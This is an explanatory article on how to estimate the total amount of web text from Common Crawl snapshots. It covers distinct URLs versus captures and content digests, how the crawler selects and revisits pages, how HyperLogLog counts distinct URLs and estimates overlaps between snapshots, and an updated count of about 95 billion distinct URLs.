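# Estimating the total stock of web text from Common Crawl snapshots

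## What Common Crawl is and how a text total is built from it

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and also the name of the nonprofit organisation that collects them. Gil Elbaz founded the organisation in 2007, the year he left Google, and its data go back to 2008. Baack (2024) recounts in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that Elbaz left because he was concerned that Google's store of data could make it a "monopoly of innovation". Common Crawl was meant to give researchers and small companies the kind of crawl that only large search engines had. According to Common Crawl, about 18 people now work there and the Elbaz Family Foundation is the main funder. Amazon Web Services hosts the files, which total more than 10 petabytes and are free for anyone to download.

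Researchers use Common Crawl's archive to estimate how much text the public web holds. They can't count it directly because nobody has a list of all the pages. They start with the number of pages Common Crawl collected, add an allowance for the ones it missed, and multiply by the average amount of text per page. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a page.

### Captures, URLs and digests

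Common Crawl publishes its archive as a series of snapshots, roughly one a month in recent years. Its crawler, CCBot, fetches pages for about two weeks for each one. The November 2026 snapshot, for example, holds 2.2 billion pages fetched between 6 and 19 November, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

"Pages" in such an announcement means captures. A capture is one stored fetch of one URL. CCBot may fetch the same URL again in later snapshots, and occasionally twice within one snapshot, and every fetch adds a capture. Common Crawl therefore also publishes the number of distinct URLs and the number of distinct content digests. A content digest is a short fingerprint computed from a capture's content. Two captures share a digest only if their content is identical byte for byte.

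If CCBot fetches a newspaper's front page in March and again in April, the archive gains two captures of one URL, with two digests because the headlines have changed. If a site serves the same article at its normal address and at a second address with a tracking code on the end, and CCBot fetches both, the archive gains two captures and two URLs but only one digest. Even a small change produces a new digest, so a page that prints the current time gets a new one at every fetch, even when the rest of the page is the same.

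The choice between these counts can change a total severalfold. Common Crawl's homepage lists over 300 billion pages, a running total of captures. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates when AI developers will exhaust the supply of human-written text. It describes the archive as having more than 250 billion web pages in one place and 75 billion unique URLs in another. Treating the larger figure as a count of distinct pages would overstate the amount of text by a factor of more than three.

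Counting only the newest snapshot gives too low a total. CCBot revisits pages less and less often if they seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026), so a single snapshot can contain far fewer of a site's pages than the crawler has already fetched and still classifies as fresh. An estimate should therefore use the union of several snapshots, which is every distinct URL that appears in at least one of them.

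### Three kinds of file

Common Crawl publishes each snapshot in three forms.

- **WARC** (Web ARChive) files hold the raw responses: what the server sent back, including the technical headers and the HTML, the code that tells a browser how to lay out the page. They also record the request that CCBot made.
- **WAT** (Web Archive Transformation) files hold metadata about those records, such as the headers, the page title and the links on the page.
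- **WET** (WARC Encapsulated Text) files hold plain text that Common Crawl's software has pulled out of the HTML.

Very little of a snapshot is text. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a release in which the compressed WET files take up about 7 percent as much space as the compressed WARC files. The share is this small even though CCBot collects few images, PDFs or other media and cuts off very long responses. The cutoff has been 5 mebibytes (about 5.2 million bytes) since March 2025 and was 1 mebibyte before that.

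Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide shows Wikipedia's article on Saturn as a raw record and as plain text. The raw record, from November 2024, is about 636,000 bytes. The plain text, from September 2023, is about 80,000 bytes, roughly an eighth as large, although the article may have changed in the fourteen months between. The plain text begins with the page's title, followed by "Jump to content", "Main menu", "Donate" and other navigation labels. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes WET files, which hold the plain text, as containing only the body text of a page, which is right only if "body" includes the menus. Other extraction software removes the menus and so extracts less text from the same page.

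### Why anyone wants the total

Interest in the total amount of web text comes mostly from artificial intelligence. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on large collections of text, much of it from Common Crawl. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 64 percent used some filtered version of the archive. Common Crawl supplied more than 80 percent of the training tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

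A language model processes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. On average, a token is about 0.8 of an English word. Developers measure training sets in tokens, so an estimate of supply has to use them too.

Villalobos and colleagues found that the training sets of notable language models had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If the supply of text grows much more slowly, training sets will eventually match it in size, and Epoch AI, the research group behind the study, gives an 80 percent chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032. A rough estimate of the stock is enough for this kind of forecast. At 2.4-fold growth a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves the date by less than ten months, and an error of a factor of ten moves it by a little over two and a half years. Someone who wants to know how much text there is, and not just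 when developers will run short of it, needs a more accurate estimate.

### The formula

The calculation has three factors:

$$\text{text stock} = \text{distinct pages} \times \text{plain-text bytes per page} \times \text{tokens per byte}$$

A byte stores one unaccented Latin letter. Villalobos and colleagues use the same product with a fourth factor, $(1+g)^{y-y_0}$, to account for growth in the stock at a rate $g$ from a base year $y_0$ to a later year $y$. This factor equals one in the base year.

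Some invented numbers show how it runs. Let the union of many snapshots contain 10 billion distinct URLs, and let the average page carry 6,000 bytes of plain text. The archive then holds 60 trillion bytes of text. If a token takes up four bytes, there is a quarter of a token per byte, and 60 trillion × 0.25 gives 15 trillion tokens. (Sources usually quote the last factor the other way up, as bytes per token. Multiplying by four where one should divide by four makes the answer sixteen times too large.)

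This total covers only the text in the archive. To extend it to a larger part of the web, the estimator has to know what share of those pages the archive contains. If the archive's 10 billion URLs are a fifth of the larger set, the set has 50 billion pages and the total becomes 75 trillion tokens. If they are a tenth, the total becomes 150 trillion.

The average must be a mean, because multiplying a median by a count does not give a total, and it must be taken over distinct pages rather than captures. Suppose an archive contains only a 1,000-byte front page, which CCBot has captured nine times, and an 11,000-byte article, which it has captured once. The mean is 2,000 bytes over the ten captures and 6,000 bytes over the two pages. Multiplying the mean over captures by the two pages gives 4,000 bytes, a third of the actual 12,000.

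For a raw total, usable text is everything that remains after software converts the HTML to plain text, before any quality filtering or deduplication. This includes spam and duplicate pages, such as copies of a press release at different URLs. Counting distinct URLs removes only repeated fetches of the same address. Epoch AI's headline figure is instead an "effective" stock, which excludes text too poor to train on and then scales up the remainder because developers can train on the same text more than once. Comparing an effective stock with a raw one requires undoing both adjustments.

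### Three populations

The formula works for any set of pages. Discussions of "the web" often refer to one of three sets, which differ greatly in size and in how well anyone can measure them.

The smallest set consists of the pages in Common Crawl. Every capture has an entry in a public index, so a researcher can count the distinct URLs and measure the text on a sample of them without guessing about pages that Common Crawl has not captured.

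The next category is the indexed web, the pages that search engines hold in their indexes. The usual stand-in is Google's index. Google does not publish a list of its pages, so the size of the index is an estimate, and the amount of text on those pages is extrapolated from the pages in Common Crawl. For this extrapolation, Villalobos and colleagues assume that the archive is a representative sample of the indexed web, which they call the stated intention of the Common Crawl team. Common Crawl does write that it tries to make every snapshot representative, but that is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. The crawl engineer whom Baack interviewed thought the crawl "reasonably representative", but the staff could not say in what respects. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes a "randomly selected subset" of each website, but according to Baack, CCBot favours domains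 that many other sites link to and takes more pages from them.

This biases the total if the missed pages are longer or shorter on average than the archived ones. In the invented example, 40 billion pages lay outside the archive. If they carried 3,000 bytes each instead of 6,000, the total would fall from 75 trillion tokens to 45 trillion, even if the page count and coverage were correct.

Villalobos and colleagues treat Common Crawl as part of the indexed web, but note in a footnote that some of its pages may not appear in any search engine. They leave these pages out, arguing that quality filters would remove most of them anyway. That is reasonable for a forecast about training data, but not for a raw total, which should include unfiltered text.

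The largest set is all web text, including closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Neither search engines nor Common Crawl can reach most of the content on these platforms. Replying to Nayak (2025) in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl wrote that its crawler, CCBot, always obeys robots.txt, the file that lists what a site doesn't want crawled, and that it never tries to log in or sends cookies. Facebook has blocked CCBot for years. CCBot can still collect some paywalled articles without detecting the paywall, because some paywalls work only in browsers that run JavaScript.

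Common Crawl can't reach text on closed platforms, so estimates for those platforms start from the number of users. Villalobos and colleagues multiply a platform's users by the amount of text a typical user posts, then divide by the platform's share of web traffic to estimate the total for the whole web. They try this with four platforms, using Reddit, which is open, as a check. The total based on Facebook's numbers is more than twenty times the total based on Reddit's. Villalobos and colleagues expect these figures to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

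Another difficulty is that the total amount of web text may not be a definite quantity. When Behrendt (2022) asked Common Crawl's mailing list *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied that the question had no answer. Servers generate many pages on request, depending on the address, the visitor's cookies or the time of day, so the number of pages one could request is unlimited. Thompson accepted that the text all servers actually send during one crawl is finite, but he saw no practical way to measure it. Lindahl agreed, and had been telling people for over a decade that the web is infinite.

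Common Crawl's crawl engineer told Baack that the archive's share of the web is "very, very small", while Villalobos and colleagues put Google's index at only about four times the archive's distinct URLs. These statements are compatible because the engineer was comparing the archive with all the URLs that exist, and Villalobos and colleagues were comparing it with the ones that Google chose to keep.

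## What decides the size of one snapshot

*October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Çelikkanat, Ostendorff and Stewart, 2025) reports 2.61 billion captures in that month's snapshot. *March 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Vaughan and Çelikkanat, 2026) reports 1.97 billion, about a quarter fewer. The number of captures depends mainly on how Common Crawl's staff run the crawler, so a smaller snapshot is not evidence that the web has shrunk.

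*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), written by three of Common Crawl's engineers, lists the main settings as page budgets for each host, thresholds on a ranking of hosts, and cut-offs for deleting URLs. A host is a full server name, such as en.wikipedia.org. One registered domain, such as wikipedia.org, can have several hosts.

### From known URLs to a fetch list

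CCBot runs on Apache Nutch, an open-source crawler. Nutch keeps a database, the CrawlDB, with one entry for each URL it has come across, including URLs it has never fetched. A crawl goes through four steps:

1. Common Crawl's staff add new URLs, called seeds, to the CrawlDB.
2. Nutch scores the URLs in the CrawlDB and selects some of them for a fetch list.
3. CCBot requests the pages on the list.
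4. Nutch updates the CrawlDB with the results, including any new links.

Seeds come from sources that include sitemaps (lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers), links picked at random from earlier snapshots, and lists of URLs that outsiders donate. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, listed these in reply to *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries* (Thompson, 2017), a question about duplicates on the organisation's mailing list.

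Common Crawl draws each month's fetch list from the CrawlDB left by the previous crawl. A page can therefore be online for years without entering a snapshot if no seed or link has led the crawler to it. The supply of seeds also affects coverage. Common Crawl reports that the number of distinct URLs in several successive snapshots combined fell in early 2015, when a steady flow of donated seeds stopped. Its staff have been able to extend the crawl themselves since autumn 2016.

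### How the crawler ranks sites

CCBot fetches only part of the CrawlDB in any one crawl. To choose that part, Common Crawl relies on harmonic centrality, which measures how few links one has to follow to reach a host from all the others. For a host $x$, it is

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from host $y$ to host $x$. A host with no path to $x$ adds nothing. Suppose three hosts link directly to a museum's site and ten more are two links away. The museum scores 3 × 1 + 10 × ½ = 8. A shop with six direct links and nothing behind them scores 6, so the museum ranks higher despite having half as many direct links.

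Nagel (2017) described rankings by harmonic centrality as less influenced by spam. This is probably because a spammer's own sites add little to one another's scores. If a spammer builds 1,000 sites that all link to one another, and no outside site links to them, each scores only 999. A host that 40 million others can reach in four links gets 10 million from those hosts alone.

Common Crawl computes the ranking on a graph of the links between hosts, which it builds from three successive crawls. *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs September, October, and November 2026* (2026) reports 250.6 million hosts in the latest graph, while the November snapshot has captures from only 41.2 million. CCBot did not necessarily skip all the other hosts, since some returned only error pages and it may have captured others in September or October.

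The graph can shrink a great deal with little effect on the snapshots. According to Common Crawl, it had 628.7 million hosts for July to September 2025 and 235.7 million for September to November, a drop of more than 60 percent. The number of hosts with captures fell by only 4 percent between the September and November snapshots, from 47 million (Vaughan, *September 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025) to 45.2 million (Vaughan, *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*, 2025).

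The ranking sets each domain's budget, which is the maximum number of pages CCBot may take from it. Nutch then scores the individual URLs, partly by the links that point to them, and adds a random value so that poorly linked pages have some chance of selection. Because of the budgets, a site can grow without making the snapshot larger. For example, a shop with a budget of 10,000 pages will contribute roughly 10,000 at most, whether it has one million product pages or two million.

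### Why the newest snapshot misses old pages

After fetching a page, Nutch sets how long to wait before fetching it again. The wait is longer for URLs with low scores, and it grows when CCBot returns and finds the page unchanged. Common Crawl said in July 2026 that this lets the crawler focus on new pages and pages that change often.

A magazine might have a front page that changes daily and 1,000 old articles that never change. Once the crawler waits ten months between visits to each article, a typical monthly snapshot contains the front page and about 100 of the articles, although the archive as a whole has all 1,001 pages. The front page also makes up a larger share of the snapshot than of the site, which can distort the average amount of text per page.

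Common Crawl's July post shows the same effect. The CrawlDB marks pages that don't yet need another visit as "fetched". By the end of the period the post covers, the number of these pages was rising steadily and was much larger than the number CCBot fetched in one crawl.

So far Common Crawl has released the "fetched" number only in a test version of its host index, a table with one row per host and crawl. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses the index's figures for how many of a host's URLs the crawler has found, how many it has fetched, and the share of found URLs that it has fetched. This share can be high even when coverage is poor. If a site has 1,000 pages, and the crawler has found 100 of them and fetched 80, the share is 80 percent, but the archive has only 8 percent of the site. An accurate sitemap can reveal the 900 pages the crawler hasn't found, but not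 every site has one.

The waiting times also affect the mix of old and new pages in a snapshot. Common Crawl reports that 768 million of the 2.2 billion captures in November 2026 were of URLs new to the archive. With shorter waits and the same number of fetches, CCBot would collect more pages already in the archive and fewer new ones.

When several URLs return identical content, Nutch keeps the shortest or simplest one and flags the others as duplicates, which CCBot revisits less often. Nagel told Thompson that in 2017 Common Crawl deleted duplicates from the CrawlDB if they had not appeared among the seeds for more than four months. A deleted URL stays off future fetch lists unless the crawler finds it again, but the page remains in older snapshots.

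### Recent releases

The number of captures can change quickly from one month to the next. Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.19 billion captures, 11 percent more than in March. Captures can also fall while the number of hosts rises. Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports slightly fewer captures than Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), but from a million more hosts.

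Common Crawl generally attributes such changes to the number of available seeds, the schedule for revisiting pages, and problems running the crawler. It has not said which of these made October 2025 so large or March 2026 so small. The March announcement describes a software upgrade that raised the share of fetches over IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, from 0.5 percent to around 31 percent, but Foppiano and colleagues do not connect the upgrade with the smaller snapshot. Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists technical changes, such as new record identifiers and a different compression format for the index, but none concerns which pages CCBot fetches.

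The comparison below covers ten of the fifteen releases from September 2025 to November 2026. Sizes are for uncompressed content, which is mostly HTML. A tebibyte (TiB) is about 1.1 trillion bytes.

| Snapshot | Captures (billions) | Size (TiB) | Hosts (millions) | Registered domains (millions) | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| September 2025 | 2.39 | 421 | 47 | 38.6 | Vaughan |
| October 2025 | 2.61 | 468 | 47 | 38.5 | Çelikkanat and colleagues |
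| November 2025 | 2.29 | 378 | 45.2 | 36.8 | Vaughan |
| March 2026 | 1.97 | 344.64 | 44 | 36.1 | Foppiano and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 2.19 | 379.2 | 43.2 | 35.4 | Common Crawl |
| July 2026 | 2.14 | 364.01 | 40.5 | 33.2 | Common Crawl |
| August 2026 | 2.14 | 360 | 40.2 | 33.1 | Paris and colleagues |
| September 2026 | 2.17 | 361.4 | 40.4 | 33.2 | Common Crawl |
| October 2026 | 2.16 | 371.19 | 41.4 | 34.3 | Common Crawl |
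| November 2026 | 2.20 | 382.14 | 41.2 | 34.2 | Common Crawl |

The other five releases of the period each have between 2.1 and 2.3 billion captures, according to Common Crawl.

In the table, March 2026 has the fewest captures but more hosts than any later month. CCBot captured about 45 pages per host that month, compared with 53 in August 2026 and 56 in October 2025. Captures rose between March and August while hosts fell, so a researcher could conclude that the web grew or shrank depending on which count they used.

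### Duplicates within a snapshot

Redirects cause a snapshot to have more captures than distinct URLs, even though a fetch list contains each URL only once. Suppose the list contains a site's home page and an old article that the site has since removed. CCBot fetches the home page, then requests the article. The server redirects it to the home page, as many sites do instead of returning an error. CCBot follows the redirect without checking whether it has already fetched the target, so it stores a second capture of the home page under the same URL.

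Such repeats used to be very common. The April 2014 snapshot has 2.64 billion captures but only 1.72 billion distinct URLs, so 35 percent of its captures are repeats. Thompson doubted that redirects could have produced more than 900 million of them, especially since he had checked about 240,000 captures without finding any URL twice. But Common Crawl splits each crawl into 100 segments, and Nagel explained that a URL can occur only once within a segment, so repeats become visible only when one compares segments. Tom Morris, another member of the mailing list, sampled about 1 percent of the snapshot's index and also found that 35 percent of captures were repeats. Some URLs appeared as many as 70 times.

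Nagel could not completely rule out a counting error in 2014, but thought the number plausible. After the September 2017 crawl, the CrawlDB held 2.9 billion redirects, and Nutch had flagged 1.15 billion of them as duplicates. By then repeats made up only 1 or 2 percent of a snapshot's captures. In March 2025 they made up about 0.5 percent, according to Common Crawl's figures, too few to matter much in an estimate of the text stock.

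Repeat captures of the same URL matter in comparisons with older snapshots. April 2014 and October 2025 have almost the same number of captures, 2.64 and 2.61 billion. But if repeats were as rare in October 2025 as in March 2025, the 2014 snapshot has about a third fewer distinct URLs than the October 2025 one.

Distinct URLs usually outnumber distinct contents, often because URLs include tracking codes and other additions after a question mark. When Morris removed the question mark and everything after it, the number of distinct URLs in his sample fell by 30 percent. Not all of the URLs eliminated this way were copies, since the text after the question mark can also select a different article or product.

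April 2014 is an exception here too, because Common Crawl's estimate of 2.25 billion distinct digests exceeds the 1.72 billion URLs. Many of the repeated captures probably differed slightly, which added digests without adding URLs. A count of digests can therefore overstate or understate the number of distinct pages.

### The cut-off for long pages

Common Crawl cuts off long responses because some of them, such as internet radio streams, never end. It raised the limit from 1 mebibyte (MiB) to 5 MiB in March 2025.

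The limit applies to the raw response, so a page can lose text even if its text alone would fit. If a page has 3 MiB of HTML with text spread evenly through the code, CCBot would have stored a third of the text under the old limit and stores all of it now. If the text came after more than a mebibyte of code, the old limit would have excluded all of it.

Raising the limit did not add any captures, but it increased the bytes that long pages contribute. The July 2017 snapshot had 2.89 billion captures and a little over 240 TiB of content, or about 91,000 bytes per capture. The November 2026 snapshot averaged about 191,000. Pages may well have become longer in those nine years, but some of the increase could come from the higher limit, so we can't tell from the totals alone how much pages have grown.

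The same problem affects any average of text per page that combines snapshots from before and after March 2025. Researchers can make the two periods comparable by cutting the newer responses to 1 MiB before extracting text. They can't restore the older ones to full length, because CCBot never stored the rest.

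## Counting distinct pages across snapshots

Adding up the sizes of Common Crawl's snapshots counts a page again every time CCBot returns to it. Common Crawl (2017) reported that the July 2017 snapshot covered 2.89 billion URLs and that about 18 percent of them, or 520 million, were also in the June snapshot. Together, the two snapshots covered over 5 billion distinct URLs, 520 million fewer than the sum of their sizes.

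The overlap would probably have been larger if Common Crawl's staff had not searched for new pages that month. They added 300 million URLs within four links of the home pages of 50 million popular hosts, and 250 million drawn at random from those hosts' sitemaps.

Across the whole archive, repeat captures outnumber distinct pages. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) report 250 billion captures of 75 billion distinct URLs, so CCBot had captured each URL about 3.3 times on average. They assume 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. At those averages, 75 billion URLs hold 131 trillion tokens, which matches their published estimate of 130 trillion for Common Crawl. Using the 250 billion captures instead would give 438 trillion.

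Villalobos and colleagues give neither a date nor a counting method for the 75 billion. The figure may well come from Common Crawl's statistics site, which publishes a running total of distinct URLs. Common Crawl estimates this total with the HyperLogLog algorithm.

### How HyperLogLog works

To count distinct URLs exactly, a program has to keep a record of every URL it has processed so that it can recognise repeats. Even if it stores only an 8-byte fingerprint of each, it needs about 17 gigabytes for one snapshot and 600 gigabytes for 75 billion URLs. In the documentation for their counting software, Common Crawl's engineers recommend skipping exact counts of URLs and digests to save storage and computing time. The software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces this documentation in *Statistics of Common Crawl monthly archives mined from URL index files*.

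HyperLogLog relies on how rarely a random string of bits begins with many zeros. Only one string in 1,024 begins with ten or more. If the longest run of zeros at the start of any string in a list is ten, the list probably contains something like 1,000 different strings. The algorithm turns this into a usable estimate in four steps:

1. It hashes each URL, which means converting it to a string of bits that looks random but is always the same for the same URL.
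2. It uses the first few bits to assign the URL to one of $m$ registers, which are small counters. Fourteen bits give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 registers.
3. It counts the zeros at the start of the remaining bits, and the register keeps the longest run so far.
4. After the last URL, it combines all the registers into one estimate.

With four registers, for example, the first two bits of a hash select the register. A URL with the hash 10 0001… goes to the register numbered 10, and the remaining bits start with a run of three zeros. If that register already holds a run of six, it stays the same.

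A second capture of the same URL has no effect either. It has the same hash, so it goes to the same register with the same run of zeros. This is why the algorithm counts distinct URLs and not captures.

A single register would give a very poor estimate, because one lucky hash could double or quadruple it. HyperLogLog therefore averages over many registers:

$$E = \frac{\alpha_m \, m^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} 2^{-R_j}}$$

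Here $R_j$ is one more than the length of the longest run in register $j$, and $\alpha_m$ is a correction factor of about 0.72 when there are many registers. The sum in the denominator limits the influence of a few unusually long runs. In a snapshot of 2.1 billion URLs, each of 16,384 registers receives about 128,000 URLs, and its longest run is typically around 17 zeros.

The standard error of the estimate, as a share of the true number, is about

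$$\frac{1.04}{\sqrt{m}}$$

With 16,384 registers, the standard error is 1.04/128, or 0.8 percent. An error of exactly 1 percent would take 10,816 registers, but the number has to be a power of two, and the next lower power, 8,192, gives 1.15 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many registers. Memory is hardly a constraint, since 16,384 registers of six bits each fit in 12 kilobytes. Common Crawl gives an error rate of 1 percent for its estimates. If this is a standard error, roughly one estimate in three will be off by more than 1 percent.

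HyperLogLog also makes unions easy to compute. Suppose two snapshots have four registers each, with the values 3, 5, 2, 4 and 4, 1, 2, 6. The registers for the union are 4, 5, 2, 6, the larger value in each position. The longest run across both snapshots is the longer of their two longest runs, so processing both lists of URLs together would give the same registers. Common Crawl can therefore keep one small set of registers per snapshot and combine any of them later without going back to the URLs.

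### Calculating the overlap

The same trick does not work for the URLs that two snapshots share. Taking the smaller value in each register tells us little, because the two values usually come from different URLs. Researchers have to find the overlap by subtraction. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of URLs in two snapshots,

$$|A \cap B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cup B|$$

Common Crawl publishes the overlaps between its snapshots as Jaccard similarities, which are the number of shared items divided by the size of the union. Replacing the union in the equation above with $|A \cap B|/J$ and solving for the overlap gives

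$$|A \cap B| = \frac{J\,(|A| + |B|)}{1 + J}$$

Two snapshots of equal size $M$ and Jaccard similarity $J$ share $2MJ/(1+J)$ pages. Dividing by $M$ gives the containment, $2J/(1+J)$, which is almost twice the Jaccard similarity when the overlap is small, so a similarity of 0.02 means that about 4 percent of each snapshot is also in the other.

Take two snapshots of 2.1 billion items with a similarity of 0.02. The overlap is 2 × 2.1 billion × 0.02 / 1.02, or about 82 million, and the union is about 4.12 billion. An error of 1 percent is 21 million for each snapshot and 41 million for the union. If the three errors are independent, they combine to

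$$\sqrt{21^2 + 21^2 + 41^2} \approx 51 \text{ million}$$

The overlap is then 82 million, with a standard error of 51 million. Two standard errors either way give a range from below zero to more than 180 million, so the calculation can't establish that the snapshots share any pages.

The errors are partly correlated, because every register of the union is copied from one of the two snapshots. Part of the error therefore cancels in the subtraction, so 51 million is probably too high. But even an error of 30 million would be more than a third of the overlap.

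Common Crawl warns that the content overlaps in its chart, which compares snapshots by digest, are small and of the same order of magnitude as the 1 percent error of the HyperLogLog estimates. Overlaps by digest are small partly because many pages change between visits, even if only in a date or an advertisement. The revisit schedule lowers them further, since CCBot waits longest before returning to pages that don't change.

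Larger overlaps can be measured more precisely. If the June 2017 snapshot was about as large as the July one, the same calculation gives an error of about 67 million on the 520 million URLs they share, or 13 percent.

A researcher who needs an accurate figure for a small overlap can instead compare a sample of the two snapshots exactly. The researcher chooses the sample by hash, keeping only items whose hash begins with the same ten bits, about one in 1,024. An item in both snapshots then enters both samples or neither. In the example above, about 80,000 shared items would remain, with a chance error of about 0.35 percent. Two independent random samples of the same size would share only about 80 items. Common Crawl's index can also be queried directly as a table, which the engineers' documentation on Ecosyste.ms recommends as a simpler and more transparent way to count.

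### New URLs and recent unions

Common Crawl's statistics site offers two other ways to avoid double counting. One is a count of the new URLs in each snapshot. Common Crawl classifies each capture as new (CCBot's first fetch of the URL), a revisit (the URL was in an earlier snapshot), or a duplicate (a repeat capture within one snapshot). Because each URL is new only once, adding the new URLs from all snapshots gives the number of distinct URLs in the archive.

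New URLs are a minority of each recent release, and their number varies a good deal from month to month. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat, 2026) reported 479 million new URLs, while Common Crawl reported 830.1 million in October from only slightly more captures.

These figures are much lower than the one on the organisation's homepage. Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* advertises 3 to 5 billion new pages a month. That is more than the total number of captures in any release since July 2025, so it can't be a current count of new URLs.

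Common Crawl counts a URL as new if the archive has not captured it before, even if the page has been online for twenty years. The monthly count therefore depends on the seeds and the revisit schedule as well as on how much people publish. *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Ostendorff, Stewart and Çelikkanat, 2025) reported 636 million new URLs among 2.29 billion captures, and *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025) reported 783 million among 2.16 billion. This increase does not mean that people published 23 percent more pages in December.

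On its statistics site, Common Crawl calculates new URLs as the difference between the running total before and after a crawl. Most of the error in the two totals cancels in the subtraction because they share nearly all their registers. Otherwise, a 1 percent error in a total of 75 billion, or 750 million URLs, could swamp the result. Chance could still move a single month's count by 10 percent or more, because a month's new URLs raise only about a hundred of the 16,384 registers. Errors matter less in a sum over many months, because each month's count starts from the total at which the previous one ended. Common Crawl does not explain in its release announcements whether the counts of new URLs given there come from these estimates.

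The other published measure is the number of distinct URLs in the last $n$ crawls combined. Common Crawl calculates it by merging the registers of those snapshots. It suits an estimate of text that was online recently, because it leaves out URLs that CCBot last captured many years ago, while the running total keeps them even after the pages have disappeared.

New-URL counts alone don't determine how many distinct pages a set of snapshots contains. The five snapshots from July to November 2026 have 10.8 billion captures, so their union can't be larger than that. It includes the roughly 2.1 billion URLs in the July snapshot and the 2.9 billion that were new in the next four months, so it has at least 5 billion. Its size within that range depends on how many revisits were to the same pages each time. Paris and colleagues model the size of such unions from the share of pages each crawl collects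 and the rate at which pages are replaced.

### Updating the 75 billion

An estimate for late 2026 should include the URLs that Common Crawl has added since Villalobos and colleagues published theirs. The table below lists the new URLs by month from July 2025 to November 2026. *July 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan, 2025) reported 763 million. Most months are fairly close to the average of 675 million. For example, *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Vaughan and Dalhuijsen, 2026) reported 626 million, and *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Vaughan, 2026) reported 668 million.

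| Snapshot | New URLs (millions) | Share of captures | Sum so far (billions) | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| July 2025 | 763 | 32% | 0.76 | Vaughan |
| August 2025 | missing | | | |
| September 2025 | missing | | | |
| October 2025 | 747 | 29% | 1.51 | Çelikkanat and colleagues |
| November 2025 | 636 | 28% | 2.15 | Ostendorff and colleagues |
| December 2025 | 783 | 36% | 2.93 | Vaughan and Nagel |
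| January 2026 | missing | | | |
| February 2026 | 626 | 30% | 3.56 | Foppiano and colleagues |
| March 2026 | 600 | 30% | 4.16 | Foppiano and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 660.5 | 30% | 4.82 | Common Crawl |
| May 2026 | 668 | 31% | 5.48 | Paris and colleagues |
| June 2026 | 479 | 23% | 5.96 | Foppiano and colleagues |
| July 2026 | 603 | 28% | 6.57 | Common Crawl |
| August 2026 | 700 | 33% | 7.27 | Paris and colleagues |
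| September 2026 | 587.2 | 27% | 7.85 | Common Crawl |
| October 2026 | 830.1 | 38% | 8.68 | Common Crawl |
| November 2026 | 767.9 | 35% | 9.45 | Common Crawl |

The fourteen counts add up to 9.45 billion, which brings the total to

$$75 + 9.45 = 84.45 \text{ billion distinct URLs}$$

This sum is too low because of the missing months. Three of them fall within the table. Common Crawl reports between 2.3 and 2.44 billion captures for each, more than for most of the other months in the table, so there is no reason to think they added unusually few URLs. The sum also leaves out every release between the 75 billion estimate and July 2025, which is about twelve more if the estimate was current in mid-2024.

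Filling all fifteen missing months with the average of 675 million adds 10.1 billion, for a total of about 95 billion. Using the lowest monthly count in the table instead gives 92 billion, and the highest gives 97 billion. This range reflects only uncertainty about the missing months. If the 75 billion was already a year out of date in 2024, the total should be about 8 billion higher.

The number of captures provides a rough check. New URLs made up 31 percent of captures in the fourteen months with counts, and distinct URLs made up 30 percent of captures in the whole archive as of 2024 (75 billion of 250 billion). The ratio seems to have changed little, and applying it to the more than 300 billion captures listed on Common Crawl's homepage gives at least 90 billion distinct URLs. This check starts from the same 75 billion, so it is not independent evidence, but a much lower or higher total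 would have suggested that the missing months were unusual.

So 95 billion is a reasonable estimate of the number of URLs that CCBot has ever captured. Fewer of them are still online, which matters when comparing the archive with Google's index, because Google has reason to drop dead pages.

### Counting by URL or by digest

So far the unit has been the URL. Common Crawl publishes the same statistics for content digests, which are hashes of the page without its HTTP headers. A researcher could instead multiply the number of distinct digests by the average text per digest. Including the headers would make the digest nearly useless, because they usually contain the time of the response, so the digest would change at almost every fetch.

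The two counts treat changes and copies differently:

| Two captures | URLs | Digests |
|---|---:|---:|
| One article, with a new date printed on the page | 1 | 2 |
| One front page, with entirely new headlines | 1 | 2 |
| Identical copies of an article at two addresses | 2 | 1 |
| Copies of an article at two addresses, with different "related stories" | 2 | 2 |

Counting by digest overstates the amount of distinct text when pages change slightly, because a new date or advertisement causes the whole page to be counted again. Counting by URL also overstates it when the same page is available at several addresses.

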